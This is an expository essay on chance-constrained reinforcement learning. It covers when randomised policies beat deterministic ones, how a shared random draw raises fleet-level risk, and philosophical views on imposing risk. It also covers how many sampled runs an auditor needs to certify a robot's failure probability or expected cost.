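*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* gives a method for training a single randomised policy directly. The method uses sampled runs to estimate how small changes to the policy would affect reward and risk, then adjusts the policy accordingly. Its guarantee is weaker than the paper's guarantee for deterministic policies. The resulting policy comes close to satisfying the conditions that any constrained optimum must satisfy, but a policy can satisfy them without being the best.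 The number of samples needed grows roughly with the cube of the required precision, so halving the permitted error takes about eight times as many. The method also tests each policy on independent runs before accepting it.

### The reported gains

#### Driving between two obstacles

Shen and colleagues first tested their method on a point that had to travel from (0, 0) to (15, 15) under random disturbances. Two circular danger zones of radius 2.5 lay in the way, with a gap about 0.6 wide between them. The reward at each step increased as the point got closer to its goal, so arriving sooner gave a higher total reward.

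To obtain deterministic policies, they planned routes around danger zones enlarged by a margin and trained neural networks to imitate the first move of each plan. A larger margin gave a safer policy. They varied the margin in 25 steps and then combined two of the resulting policies into a flipping-based policy.

With a failure probability of 17% for both policies, the mean reward over 1,000 simulations was 0.8667 for the deterministic policy and 1.8259 for the flipping-based policy. The deterministic policy steered the point around the danger zones because the gap was too risky. The flipping-based policy sometimes steered it through the gap, and otherwise took a wider detour than the deterministic policy to offset the added risk. This advantage lasted until the failure probability reached about 22%, when the deterministic policy could use the gap too.

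Like the choice between the detour and the gap, the example involves a large jump in both risk and reward. It was designed to show when randomising helps, so the doubling of the reward does not indicate the typical gain.

#### Safety Gym

The tests in Safety Gym used cost limits instead of failure bounds. Shen and colleagues trained policies with four algorithms (CPO, PCPO, P3O and CUP) on two navigation tasks and plotted the average reward against the cost limit. As expected from the geometry, mixing policies increased the average reward at the same expected cost only where the curve was convex.

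The gains were uneven, and the mixtures had wider error bars than the original policies. The paper attributes this to the Gaussian noise in both policies being combined. Each result comes from three or five training runs with different random seeds.

That noise makes the original policies random already, which affects what the comparison means. If an algorithm found the best randomised policy for every cost limit, its reward curve could not have a convex stretch, since a mixture of two of its policies would beat the ones in between. The convex stretches therefore show that the trained policies were not optimal. The cause may be imperfect training or the restriction to Gaussian noise around a single action, which cannot represent a choice between two very different actions. In either case, mixing made up for some of the shortfall. The tests do not measure how much the best randomised policy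 gains over the best deterministic one.

### Deterministic substitutes for a coin

A controller that makes many decisions often does not need to randomise. Suppose the robot's journey consists of ten independent legs, and on each it can go cautiously, with a failure probability of 0.1% and a reward of 1, or fast, with a failure probability of 0.9% and a reward of 2. If it always goes fast on the first five legs and cautiously on the rest, it earns 15 and fails in 4.9% of runs. This fixed plan does as well as the fair coin did for the original two routes, because choosing leg by leg gives the robot many levels of risk between going cautiously throughout and going fast throughout.

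Noise in the system can also replace the coin flip. Suppose the robot is equally likely to start anywhere on a one-metre stretch of the kerb, and that its starting position doesn't affect the risk or reward of either route. It can take the fast route when it starts in the left half and the other route otherwise. This policy is deterministic because the position determines the route, but it still earns 15 on average and fails in 5% of runs, the same as flipping a fair coin.

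#### When this always works

Feinberg and Piunovskiy prove that such a substitute always exists if the system is *atomless*, meaning that no single state has a positive probability, either as the starting state or as the next state after any action. Positions with Gaussian noise are an example. For every policy, including randomised and history-dependent ones, there is then a deterministic policy that depends only on the present state and has exactly the same expected totals. The result covers any finite number of rewards and costs, so a designer with several limits doesn't need randomisation either.

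An earlier result by Dvoretzky and colleagues covers single-step decisions. For longer processes, Feinberg and Piunovskiy argue in part that one deterministic policy can be changed gradually into another by using the second in more and more states. No single state has positive probability, so the expected totals change without jumps. With one total, the intermediate policies therefore reach every value between those of the original two. With two or more, the path of totals may bend away from the straight line between the endpoints, which the proof handles by induction on the number of totals.

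The theorem applies to failure probabilities if the state includes the safety flag. It also applies to undiscounted totals if long runs are rare enough that the expected number of steps a run takes after step n, maximised over all policies, shrinks to zero as n grows. A task with a fixed maximum length always meets this condition.

#### What this implies for the experiments

The obstacle example has Gaussian disturbances and almost meets the theorem's conditions, but every run starts at exactly (0, 0), so the starting state is not atomless. After one step, the position has a continuous distribution, so for any fixed first action the theorem applies to everything that follows. A deterministic policy that uses the time, the safety flag and the exact position could therefore match any randomised policy with the same first action.

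Randomising the first action probably adds little, since the point can still change course later. Most of the difference between 0.8667 and 1.8259 is then probably due to which deterministic policies were compared. All 25 used the same method with different margins, and none used the noise of the first few steps to decide between the gap and the detour.

The theorem is less directly relevant to Safety Gym. The tests used random starting positions, but the theorem also requires continuous noise in every transition.

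A deterministic substitute may also be harder to find or use than a random number generator. In the kerb example, the position made no difference to the risk. When position does affect the risk, the policy may have to divide the states into many thin, interleaved regions to get the averages right, and such a pattern may be hard for a neural network to learn. A small sensor error could also make the policy act as if the robot were in a different region.

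#### Limits that apply to every state

The substitute can exceed the limit if the limit applies to each starting state separately. The robot on the kerb fails in 5% of runs on average, but in 9% of those that start in the left half. Its policy would therefore break a 5% limit that applied to every starting position, while the coin-flip policy would meet it because its failure rate is 5% from each one.

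Feinberg and Piunovskiy's theorem does not apply here because it assumes a fixed starting distribution and a finite number of totals, whereas a separate limit for each position on the kerb amounts to infinitely many constraints. A window chance constraint in a system with continuous states also amounts to infinitely many constraints, so randomising may still bring a gain there, even if the system is itself very noisy.

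## What a failure probability means when the policy itself is random

A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between the two routes fails in 5% of runs. Once the coin has landed, its risk of failure is either 1% on the cautious route or 9% on the fast one. A regulator who sets a limit of 5% has to specify whether it applies to the overall failure rate or to the risk after the toss.

### Before and after the draw

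*Before the draw*, the failure probability averages over the policy's own random choices as well as the noise in the system. *After the draw*, the choice is known and only the noise remains. Each rule that a mixed policy might draw is a *branch*. If the policy draws rule i with probability wᵢ, and runs under that rule fail with probability fᵢ, the failure probability before the draw is

f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

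and after the draw it is one of the fᵢ. For a deterministic policy the two are the same.

A limit on f does not limit the failure probability of any single branch. Suppose a third route crosses a motorway, fails in 81% of runs and earns 120. A robot that takes this route in one run out of 20, and the cautious route otherwise, fails in 5% of runs and earns 15.5 on average, slightly more than the fair coin earns. Under a limit on the average, this is the best policy, even though the robot is far more likely to fail than to succeed when it takes the third route.

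A failure probability changes as more becomes known, so there has to be a reason for applying the limit after the draw. A route that fails in 5% of runs overall may fail in 9% of them in the rain and 1% in dry weather. Someone who knew every detail of the noise would give each run a failure probability of either 0% or 100%, and a limit applied to those probabilities would forbid all risk. A plausible reason to treat the coin flip as known, but not the noise, is that the robot knows how the coin landed and could still take the other route, whereas nobody at the depot knows whether a child will step off the kerb. By the same reasoning, the rain should count as known if the robot can see it.

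### Three places for the coin

A controller can randomise at every step, as a flipping-based policy does, or once per run, as a mixed policy does. An operator can also randomise once per deployment: pick one rule at random, install it on every robot and keep it for months.

For a single run, randomising at every step can achieve exactly what randomising once at the start achieves, if the policy remembers its history. Harold Kuhn proved this for games in 1953, and Robert Aumann addressed infinite games in 1964. A mixed strategy chooses a complete plan at random at the outset, while a behavioural strategy chooses each move at random when it is due. According to *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015), if a player has *perfect recall*, meaning she never forgets what she knew or did, every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that gives the same probabilities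 over final outcomes. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) also proves the converse. Schmid and colleagues rely on the equivalence when they search only among mixed policies for the best randomised one.

To convert a mixed policy into a step-by-step one, the robot considers only the rules that would have produced its actions so far. After a history h, it takes action a with probability

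π(a | h) = (weight of the rules that fit h and then choose a) / (weight of all the rules that fit h)

Suppose the robot is heading for a pillar and has to steer to the same side for three steps to clear it. If it draws at the start between a rule that always steers left and one that always steers right, it never hits the pillar. In the step-by-step version, it picks a side at random at the first step and then keeps to that side, because only one rule fits what it has done. A robot without memory that tosses a fresh coin at each step would steer the same way three times in only a quarter of runs and hit the pillar in the rest. The mixtures that Shen and colleagues trained carry the same risk because they redraw between two policies at every step, so their failure probability need not be the average of the two policies' failure probabilities.

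If only reward and failure probability matter, the robot needs to keep track of only the state, the time and a safety flag that records whether a violation has already occurred. Suppose a robot tosses a fair coin once to decide whether to dash across two roads or wait at both, and each dash carries a 10% chance of a violation. It fails in 9.5% of runs. If it tossed a new coin at each road, it would fail in 9.75%. It can get back to 9.5% by using the flag at the second road, where it always dashes if it has already had a violation and otherwise dashes with probability 47.4%. This probability is below 50% because, under the original policy, a run with no violation at the first road is slightly more likely to be one in which the robot waits.

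Kuhn's theorem also assumes that players maximise expected utility. Aryal and Stauber (2014), in *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players*, give an example that illustrates the theorem's limits when players consider a set of possible probabilities and judge a plan by the worst of them. Suppose, for illustration, that such a player must choose between two routes. Roadworks have made one fail 9% of the time and the other 1%, and nobody knows which is which. Either route alone has a worst-case failure probability of 9%, while choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees a 5% failure probability. Once the coin has landed, the worst case is 9% again.

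The equivalence does not extend to several runs that share one draw. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) states the theorem as an "if and only if", so without perfect recall, some mixed strategy has no behavioural equivalent. A fleet of robots that cannot see each other lacks perfect recall, even if one operator owns them all, because no robot knows what the others have done. If each robot draws its own actions, their choices are independent whatever the probabilities, so the fleet needs a common draw to make all the robots take the same route on the same day.

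### A fleet of 1,000 robots

Suppose 1,000 robots each make one run a day, with noise that is independent across runs. Each morning, the operator can toss a separate coin for each robot or a single coin for the whole fleet.

| | Separate coins | One shared coin |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of each run before the draw | 5% | 5% |
| Average number of failures per day | 50 | 50 |
| What a typical day looks like | 50 failures, give or take 7 | About 10 failures or about 90 |
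| Chance of more than 70 failures in a day | 0.2% | 49% |
| Chance that two given robots both fail | 0.25% | 0.41% |

Anyone who watched only two robots would hardly notice the difference, since the correlation between their failures is about 0.03. It matters for the fleet because there are so many pairs. For n robots, the variance of the daily number of failures is

n f(1 − f) + n(n − 1)v

where v is the variance of the failure probability across the branches. With separate coins the second term is absent. With a shared coin, the two branches lie 4 percentage points either side of the average, so v = 0.04² = 0.0016. For 1,000 robots, the first term is 47.5 and the second is about 1,598. For one robot the second term is zero, which is why a definition of failure probability for a single run cannot tell the two fleets apart.

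How much a bad day matters depends on the harm. It matters a great deal to a town whose hospital can treat only 70 casualties a day. If only the yearly total counts, a shared coin tossed every morning matters less, because good and bad days partly cancel out. Over 250 working days, both fleets average 12,500 failures, with a standard deviation of about 110 for separate coins and 640 for a shared daily coin. If the shared coin is tossed only once a year, the total is either about 2,500 or about 22,500, never near the average. Schmid and colleagues note that their joint constraint concerns expectations, meaning infinitely many trials from the same starting state, whereas an operator who tosses once per deployment makes only one trial.

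Operators can create a shared coin by accident. Software usually takes its random numbers from a generator that computes a fixed sequence from a starting value, the *seed*. If an operator copies the same program and seed onto 1,000 robots, their supposedly separate coins all land the same way.

The operator could also send exactly 500 robots each way instead of flipping a coin for each robot. The average reward is still 15 per run, and the number of failures varies slightly less than with separate coin flips. But someone then has to decide which 500 robots take the fast route, and therefore who faces the greater risk.

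### Whether a fair lottery justifies the greater risk

Suppose each robot serves a different street and endangers only the people there. If a fixed list determines which streets get the fast robot, residents of 500 streets face a 9% chance of failure each day, and everyone else faces 1%. If the choice is instead made by a separate coin toss for each street every morning, all streets have the same chance of failure before the toss, although about 500 still get the fast robot on any given day.

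In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) argued that such chances matter. If only one of two people can have a good, tossing a coin for it seems better than handing it to one of them, even though one person wins and the other loses either way. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) distinguish two explanations for this, using David Wasserman's labels. On the *prophylactic* view, the lottery is fair because it prevents favouritism, so a rota that sent the fast robot to each street on alternate days would do as well. On the *distributive* view, the chance itself has value, and the loser has received an equal share of it.

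Neither explanation justifies choosing a 5% risk over a 1% risk. A fair lottery settles who bears a danger but not how much danger there should be, and robots that always go cautiously treat every street equally without a lottery. Anyone who prefers the coin flip to constant caution must therefore argue that the extra risk is acceptable to the people who bear it.

#### Judging the risk before the draw

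Frick makes such an argument in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). He works within contractualism, the moral theory associated with T. M. Scanlon, under which an action is right only if one can justify it to each person individually. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) sets out Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.

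Suppose that for one child, Ann, full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The risky vaccine is then worth 9.99 to her on average, and the safe one 8. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the risky vaccine, and the same holds for every other child. Frick concludes that the risky vaccine is justifiable to all of them. He would reject a third vaccine that is certain to fail for 1,000 children whose names are known, although about as many children would die as with the risky one.

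People who judge the risk after the draw choose the safe vaccine, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Frick's side has the powerful reply that this verdict hardly depends on the size of the risk. If the risky vaccine failed for one child in 100,000, about ten children would still die, each with the same complaint. A standard that strict would rule out many ordinary activities.

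#### Judging it after the draw

Rüger answers that the view from before the draw gives too much weight to ignorance. In his main case, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. He will either shoot at the weak box and kill the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with disfigurements that lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. The single shot then gives each hostage an expected well-being of 9.62, against 9.52 for the 25 shots, so Frick's view favours the killing. Rüger cannot see why making the glass opaque should change the verdict.

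The coins raise the same problem. After the morning's draw, the operator's computer holds a list of the streets that will get the fast robot. It would be odd if sending the robots were permissible only while nobody had opened the file. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes to discount complaints by objective risk instead of by what people know. On that view, leaving the file unopened presumably doesn't help the operator, because the risk is already either 9% or 1% after the draw.

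Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve object on grounds of rationality. A stranger, Teresa, can treat two children who are going blind. One medicine leaves both considerably impaired, an outcome worth 0.8 to each. The other fully restores the sight of one child, chosen by a coin toss, and leaves the other child severely impaired. These outcomes are worth 1 and 0.65, so the second medicine is worth 0.825 to each child on average. But if Teresa cares enough about the worse-off child to prefer the first medicine however the coin lands, she knows what she would choose with full information, so she should choose it now.

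Their principle does not settle the case of a single robot, because a regulator with full information would prefer the fast route on the many occasions when it harms nobody. It applies more strongly to the fleet. If each robot flips its own coin, there are about 50 failures a day, compared with about 10 if every robot goes cautiously, and this difference hardly depends on luck. A regulator who would refuse the 40 extra failures if she knew the victims' names has little reason to accept them because she does not. This argument stretches the principle slightly, since the principle requires the same preference in every possible outcome and there is a tiny chance that the coins lead to fewer failures.

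Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow for Diamond's point. If the distributive view is correct, "harmed after a fair chance" is a different outcome from "harmed with no chance", and Teresa may take the difference into account. She then has to decide how much having had a fair chance compensates for the harm.

Ann herself benefits from the risk she runs with the vaccine, whereas a pedestrian gains nothing from a robot delivering a parcel faster. The pedestrian's complaint about extra danger seems stronger than a customer's complaint about a slower delivery, and if so, Frick's view would also keep the robots on the cautious route. The two sides disagree about the coin only where the people at risk share in the reward, as in a town where every resident is a customer. Even there, the view from before the draw has trouble with compensation after an accident. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*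 argues that this view cannot explain why the victims of a permitted risk should receive any.

### Three ways to write the requirement

The regulator can limit the failure probability averaged over the coin toss, limit it on every branch, or limit the average and also specify where the operator tosses the coin. The results below are for the original two routes and a 5% limit.

| Requirement | Best policy | Average reward | Failures in 1,000 runs | Highest risk in any run |
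|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average at most 5% | Fair coin, tossed anywhere | 15 | About 50, or about 10 or 90 with a shared coin | 9% |
| Every branch at most 5% | Always cautious | 10 | About 10 | 1% |
| Average at most 5%, with a separate coin for each run | Fair coin at the depot | 15 | About 50 | 9% |

#### Limiting the average

This requirement does not reduce the reward, but it permits the shared coin and, if the route is available, an occasional dash across the motorway. It must also specify when the risk is calculated. If the limit applied to the current risk, a robot whose coin had just landed on the fast route would face a 9% risk and would have to keep tossing until the coin selected the cautious route. Fleurbaey (2010), in *Assessing risky social situations*, reports the same objection to valuing fair chances: why not toss a new coin before handing over the prize? He cites a reply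 by Epstein and Segal, who let decisions depend on the past and calculate expected values at only one relevant time, so that one toss is enough. For the robot, the regulator can set that time as the moment before the toss at the depot.

#### Limiting every branch

Applying the limit to every branch reduces the reward by a third in the example. It also removes the reason to randomise, because a mixture never has a higher expected reward than its best branch, and that branch is now permitted by itself. The reduction would be smaller if there were another route that failed in 5% of runs and had a reward of 12.

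A policy that randomises at each step can be divided into branches in more than one way. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, and a dash across the road leads to a violation 10% of the time in either. The robot observes the weather, then tosses a fair coin to decide whether to dash. This policy is an even mixture of "always dash", which fails in 10% of runs, and "never dash", which fails in none. It is also an even mixture of "dash only in the rain" and "dash only when dry", each of which fails in 5%. Both descriptions give the same probability to every possible run, but the policy breaks a 5% limit on each branch under the first description and meets it under the second. The regulator can avoid this by limiting the risk given everything the robot knows when it acts, including the weather and the result of the coin toss. Every dash then counts as a 10% risk, which exceeds the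 limit.

#### Limiting the average and placing the coin

Requiring a separate coin flip for each run does not reduce the average reward in the example, and it prevents the days with 90 failures. It does not protect the street that gets the fast robot. The regulator can add a looser ceiling on each branch's failure probability, such as 10%, which would still permit the fair coin but exclude the motorway. If the motorway route existed, this ceiling would reduce the best average reward from 15.5 to 15.

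The requirement should say that nothing common to the runs, whether a coin flip or anything else, may decide which route they take. An operator could program every robot to take the fast route whenever the midnight temperature, in tenths of a degree, ends in an even digit. That policy is deterministic, but the whole fleet would still go fast or slow together. This requirement also helps an auditor, who learns much less from sampled runs if they all share one draw.

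## Certifying a failure bound from sampled runs

An auditor usually has less access than the designer. Suppose she can run the robot as often as she likes and see whether each run fails, but cannot read its policy. She wants to issue a *certificate*, a statement that the failure probability is at most ε. The runs she samples might be unrepresentative, so she accepts a small probability δ of certifying a policy whose failure probability exceeds ε. With δ = 5%, her procedure has 95% confidence.

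She can do this if the runs are independent and come from the same conditions as deployment, including the same starting states, noise and random choices by the policy. Every run then has the same failure probability f, and the number of failures in n runs follows the binomial distribution:

P(k failures in n runs) = C(n, k) fᵏ (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs fail. The policy affects this formula only through f. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, accordingly treat a robot simulator as an elaborate random number generator. Their bounds apply to deterministic and randomised policies alike, and the number of runs they require does not depend on how complicated the robot is.

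A robot that tosses a fair coin at the depot before each run is therefore as easy to audit as a deterministic robot that fails in 5% of runs. But the auditor cannot tell the coin-tossing robot apart from the robot that crosses the motorway in one run out of 20, which also fails in 5% of runs, because she certifies the failure probability as it stands before the random draw.

### Clean runs

The simplest test certifies the policy if all n runs are clean, meaning free of violations. A policy with failure probability f passes with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Among policies that break the limit, those just above ε are the most likely to pass, and their chance is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. The test is therefore valid if

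(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

| Limit on the failure probability | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 66 |
| 5% | 59 | 135 |
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 1 in a million | About 3.0 million | About 6.9 million |

At 95% confidence, the required number of runs n is roughly 3/ε. Raising the confidence to 99.9% (δ = 0.1%) only slightly more than doubles n, but dividing ε by ten multiplies n by about ten. The US launch rule limits the risk to each member of the public to one in a million per launch, and checking that limit by sampling would take about 3 million launches, which is impractical.

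The 5% error rate is the chance that a given unsafe policy passes, whereas the share of certified policies that are unsafe also depends on which policies developers submit. Suppose they submit 1,000 policies for certification against a 5% failure limit, of which 900 fail in 6% of runs and 100 fail in 1%. About 23 of the unsafe policies and 55 of the safe ones pass the 59-run test, so about 30% of the certified policies exceed the limit.

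### Allowing some failures

If some runs fail, the auditor can still calculate an upper bound on the failure probability. The *Clopper–Pearson* bound, published in 1934, is the largest failure probability f for which the chance of k or fewer failures in n runs is at least δ. With no failures in 59 runs, the bound at 95% confidence is 4.95%. With one failure it is 7.8%, so the policy cannot be certified at 5%. Vincent and colleagues use an equivalent bound and note that no method can improve on it without adding randomness.

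The auditor can also decide in advance to tolerate a few failures and make more runs to compensate. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, she needs 59 runs if she allows no failures, 93 if she allows one and 124 if she allows two. Nuclear engineers who check reactor designs by simulation use the same numbers, based on the statistician Samuel Wilks's work in the 1940s.

Wilks studied measured quantities, and his sample sizes also apply to costs. With 95% confidence, at most 5% of runs cost more than the most expensive of 59 sampled runs. An auditor can therefore certify a budget-exceedance constraint by counting each over-budget run as a failure.

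#### How often a good policy passes

A valid test can still reject many safe policies. The cautious robot fails in 1% of runs, a fifth of what the regulator allows, but passes the 59-run test only 0.99⁵⁹ ≈ 55% of the time. At lower limits, a policy five times as safe as required also passes a zero-failure test about 55% of the time. To pass the 59-run test 95% of the time, a policy would have to fail in fewer than 0.09% of runs.

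Longer tests that allow a few failures are fairer to good policies:

| Failures allowed | Runs | Chance of passing if 1% of runs fail | Chance of passing if 3% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 17% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 23% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 28% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% | 32% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% | 37% |

A policy that fails in exactly 5% of runs meets the limit, but it has at most a 5% chance of passing each of these tests. This is a problem for optimisation because the best policy under a failure bound tends to use all the risk the bound permits. Choosing between the two routes with a fair coin is optimal under the 5% limit, but that policy will almost certainly fail the audit. A designer who expects an audit has to aim for a lower failure rate and give up some reward. A robot that takes the fast route a quarter of the time fails in 3% of runs, and even it passes the 181-run test only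 37% of the time.

### Testing again and stopping early

A developer whose policy fails the 59-run test might run the test again. If the policy's failure probability is just above 5%, it has about a 4.8% chance of passing each attempt and about a 50% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. With enough attempts, a pass is almost certain. An auditor who sees only the passing attempt cannot tell that earlier ones failed.

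Extending a test after seeing the results causes a similar problem. Suppose the auditor checks for zero failures after 59 runs, at most one after 93 and at most two after 124, and certifies the policy at the first check it passes. Each check is valid by itself, but a policy just above the limit passes at least one of them 9.3% of the time, almost twice the permitted error rate. If she applies the Clopper–Pearson bound after every run and keeps testing until the policy passes, this chance approaches 100% for policies only slightly above the limit.

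One remedy is to divide δ among the attempts. The auditor can allow an error probability of 2.5% on the first attempt and halve it on each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%, however many attempts there are. For a 5% limit on the failure probability, the first attempt then needs 72 clean runs, the second 86 and the third 99. Each attempt must use only new runs. The developer may change the policy between attempts, because the total still bounds the chance that any unsafe version passes.

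#### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, also from the 1940s, lets the auditor check after every run. She picks a failure probability that a good policy might have, say 1%, to compare with the 5% limit. Her score starts at 1. After each clean run she multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, because a clean run is slightly more likely at 1% than at 5%. After each failure she multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. She issues the certificate if the score reaches 20.

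If the policy fails in exactly 5% of runs, the average multiplier is

0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1

The score therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 in a fair game and cannot go into debt. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. For a policy that fails more often, the game is unfavourable and the chance is smaller still. The error rate is therefore at most 5% however often the auditor checks the score. Her guess of 1% affects only how quickly the test finishes.

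A policy without failures reaches a score of 20 after 73 runs, and each failure cancels the gain from about 39 clean runs. If the auditor also rejects the policy when the score falls to 1/20, a policy that fails in 1% of runs passes at least 95% of the time and needs roughly 110 runs on average, compared with 181 for the fixed test with a similar pass rate.

A *confidence sequence* extends this idea to a bound that the auditor can update after every run. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the bounds in the sequence are correct at once, so she can stop at any time and report the latest one. She doesn't have to choose a limit or guess a good policy's failure probability in advance, but she needs more runs. One simple version, which gives equal weight to every possible failure probability, needs 158 runs without a failure to bring the bound below 5%.

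### Certifying an expected cost

An average is often much harder to certify than a failure probability. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the auditor sees no violations in any run. She needs 29 runs to certify a failure probability of at most 0.1, but 2,995 runs to certify an expected number of violations of at most 0.1.

The second number follows from the worst case, in which every step of a failed run is a violation and E[N] is 100 times the failure probability. To guarantee that E[N] is at most 0.1, she must certify that the failure probability is at most 0.001, which takes 2,995 clean runs. Fewer runs are not enough. Controller B from the earlier comparison fails in only 0.1% of runs but then violates the constraint at every step, so its E[N] is exactly 0.1. A very slightly worse controller exceeds the limit but still has about a 0.999ⁿ chance of n clean runs, which doesn't fall to 5%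 until n reaches 2,995.

More generally, if the total cost of a run is between 0 and B, certifying an average of at most ξ from clean runs takes

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ξ/B)

Certification takes many runs when the limit ξ is small compared with B, the cost of the worst possible run. For a task of 1,000 steps, certifying an average of at most 0.1 violations per run takes about 30,000 clean runs. If the limit is instead an average of five violations in 100 steps, ξ/B is 5% and 59 clean runs are enough. A failure probability is the special case with B = 1, so certifying that it is at most 0.1 takes 29 clean runs, whatever the task's length.

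In training, by contrast, expected costs are the more convenient requirement. A designer can train with a cost limit and have the auditor check the failure probability of the finished policy, but the certificate gives little information about how long violations last.

#### When some runs have costs

The calculation above works only if every run is clean. For the general case, Vincent and colleagues sort the n observed costs from smallest to largest and calculate

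g = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

The upper bound on expected cost is the average cost of the sampled runs after the fraction g with the lowest costs is replaced by runs at the maximum cost B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true expected cost is no higher than this bound.

The method is valid for any distribution of costs up to B, but this generality makes it inefficient when all observed costs are zero. The bound is then gB. With B = 100, reducing it to 0.1 takes about 1.5 million runs, 500 times as many as the direct argument requires. In simulations with 100 runs and 80% confidence, Vincent and colleagues found their bounds on expected cost and CVaR somewhat loose, but those on failure probability and cost percentiles quite tight.

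#### Costs without an upper bound

If the cost has no known maximum, sampled runs alone cannot certify its average. Suppose an auditor sees 3,000 runs without any cost. The robot might still cause damage of 10 billion units in one run out of a billion, for an average of 10 units per run, and the auditor would have had only a 3 in a million chance of seeing this. More runs would not solve the problem, because the accident could always be rarer and its cost proportionally higher. Vincent and colleagues give the same argument for both the average and CVaR. The argument does not apply to the budget-exceedance constraint, which depends on how often runs go over budget and not on how far.

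The auditor therefore needs an assumption about extreme costs. The task may set a maximum, as when the cost is a count of violations over 100 steps, or she may be willing to assume that very large costs are very rare. Vincent and colleagues also suggest capping the cost at a chosen value. This makes the calculation possible, but the result applies to the capped cost. If a death is assigned a cost of 1 million units and the cap is 1,000, the certified average counts the death as 1,000 units.

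### Choosing a policy and certifying it with the same runs

All these guarantees require the policy to be fixed before the test. Suppose a developer trains 20 policies, all with failure probabilities just above 5%, and tests each with 59 runs. The chance that at least one passes is 63%. If the developer then submits that policy with its test results, the guarantee does not hold, even though each test was run correctly.

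Vincent and colleagues make the point with 100 identical policies. Their test results differ by luck, so picking the best result picks the luckiest one, and its bound is too optimistic. If each bound is correct with probability 1 − δ and the m candidates have independent runs, the lowest bound is guaranteed to be correct only with probability (1 − δ)ᵐ. To restore the intended confidence, they test each candidate at a stricter error rate:

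δ′ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)

With 20 candidates and δ = 5%, δ′ is about 0.26%, and certifying a 5% limit takes 117 clean runs per candidate instead of 59. The number grows slowly, to 193 for 1,000 candidates and 328 for a million, but the developer has to do that many runs for every candidate.

The correction can be stricter than necessary. If one policy is so much better than the others that it always has the lowest bound, only that bound has to be correct, and no correction is needed. But the auditor does not know this in advance and has to allow for the worst case. Reusing the same random seeds for every candidate makes the results dependent, so the auditor still needs a correction, at the slightly stricter rate δ/m.

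Vincent and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated robotic hand that had to turn an egg of uncertain density and friction. They ran each of 20 fixed movement sequences 30 times and bounded the cost that 70% of runs stay below. To have 80% confidence in the bound for the sequence they chose, they needed nearly 99% confidence in the bound for each candidate. Over 500 repetitions, the corrected bound for the chosen sequence held at least 80% of the time, while the uncorrected bound fell short of 80%.

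A developer can often avoid the correction by choosing a policy with one set of runs and certifying it with another. The chosen policy then needs only 59 new failure-free runs, however many candidates were considered. For a similar reason, Vincent and colleagues advise using new runs to bound the cost of a policy that has passed a safety test, since the runs that helped it pass may have been unusually good.

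#### Shen and colleagues' finite-sample theorem

The same issue affects Theorem 8 of Shen and colleagues, which concerns safety during training. At each update, their algorithm looks for a better policy whose estimated safety cost stays within a limit. The estimate comes from N sampled transitions, so it may be wrong, and the algorithm therefore tightens the limit by a margin d. According to the theorem, the new policy satisfies the window chance constraint with probability greater than

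1 − exp(−2N d² (1 − γ_c)²)

provided that the window is short enough, the safety discount factor γ_c is large enough and the other settings of the update are suitable.

The proof uses *Hoeffding's inequality* to bound the probability that a policy which breaks the limit will look acceptable in the sample. For N independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that their average exceeds its expected value by x or more is at most exp(−2Nx²). This step is sound for a policy fixed in advance, but the proof then applies the bound to the policy that the algorithm selects after seeing the sample.

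That step does not follow. If 100 bad policies each had an independent 1% chance of looking acceptable, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. The algorithm might well choose it, since risky policies often earn more. For a finite list of m candidates, multiplying the error probability by m would repair the proof. A neural network with continuous parameters has infinitely many candidates, so the proof would need a further argument that similar policies have similar estimates.

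Even if the formula were right, it would require an impractical amount of data. With γ_c = 0.995, as in the paper's experiments, and a margin of 0.01, 95% confidence takes

N = ln 20 / (2 × 0.01² × 0.005²) ≈ 600 million transitions

for a single update. The paper's training runs used 40,000 steps per epoch for 500 epochs, or 20 million steps in total. With the 40,000 steps of one epoch, the formula guarantees safety with a probability of only 0.02%.

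So many transitions are needed because the constraint adds up risk over a long future. With γ_c = 0.995, the risk per transition is multiplied by 200, so a margin of 0.01 in the total corresponds to 0.00005 per transition. A larger margin reduces the number of transitions, but for a limit of 5% it has to stay below 0.05. Even a margin close to 0.05 would require about 24 million transitions and leave almost no room for risk.

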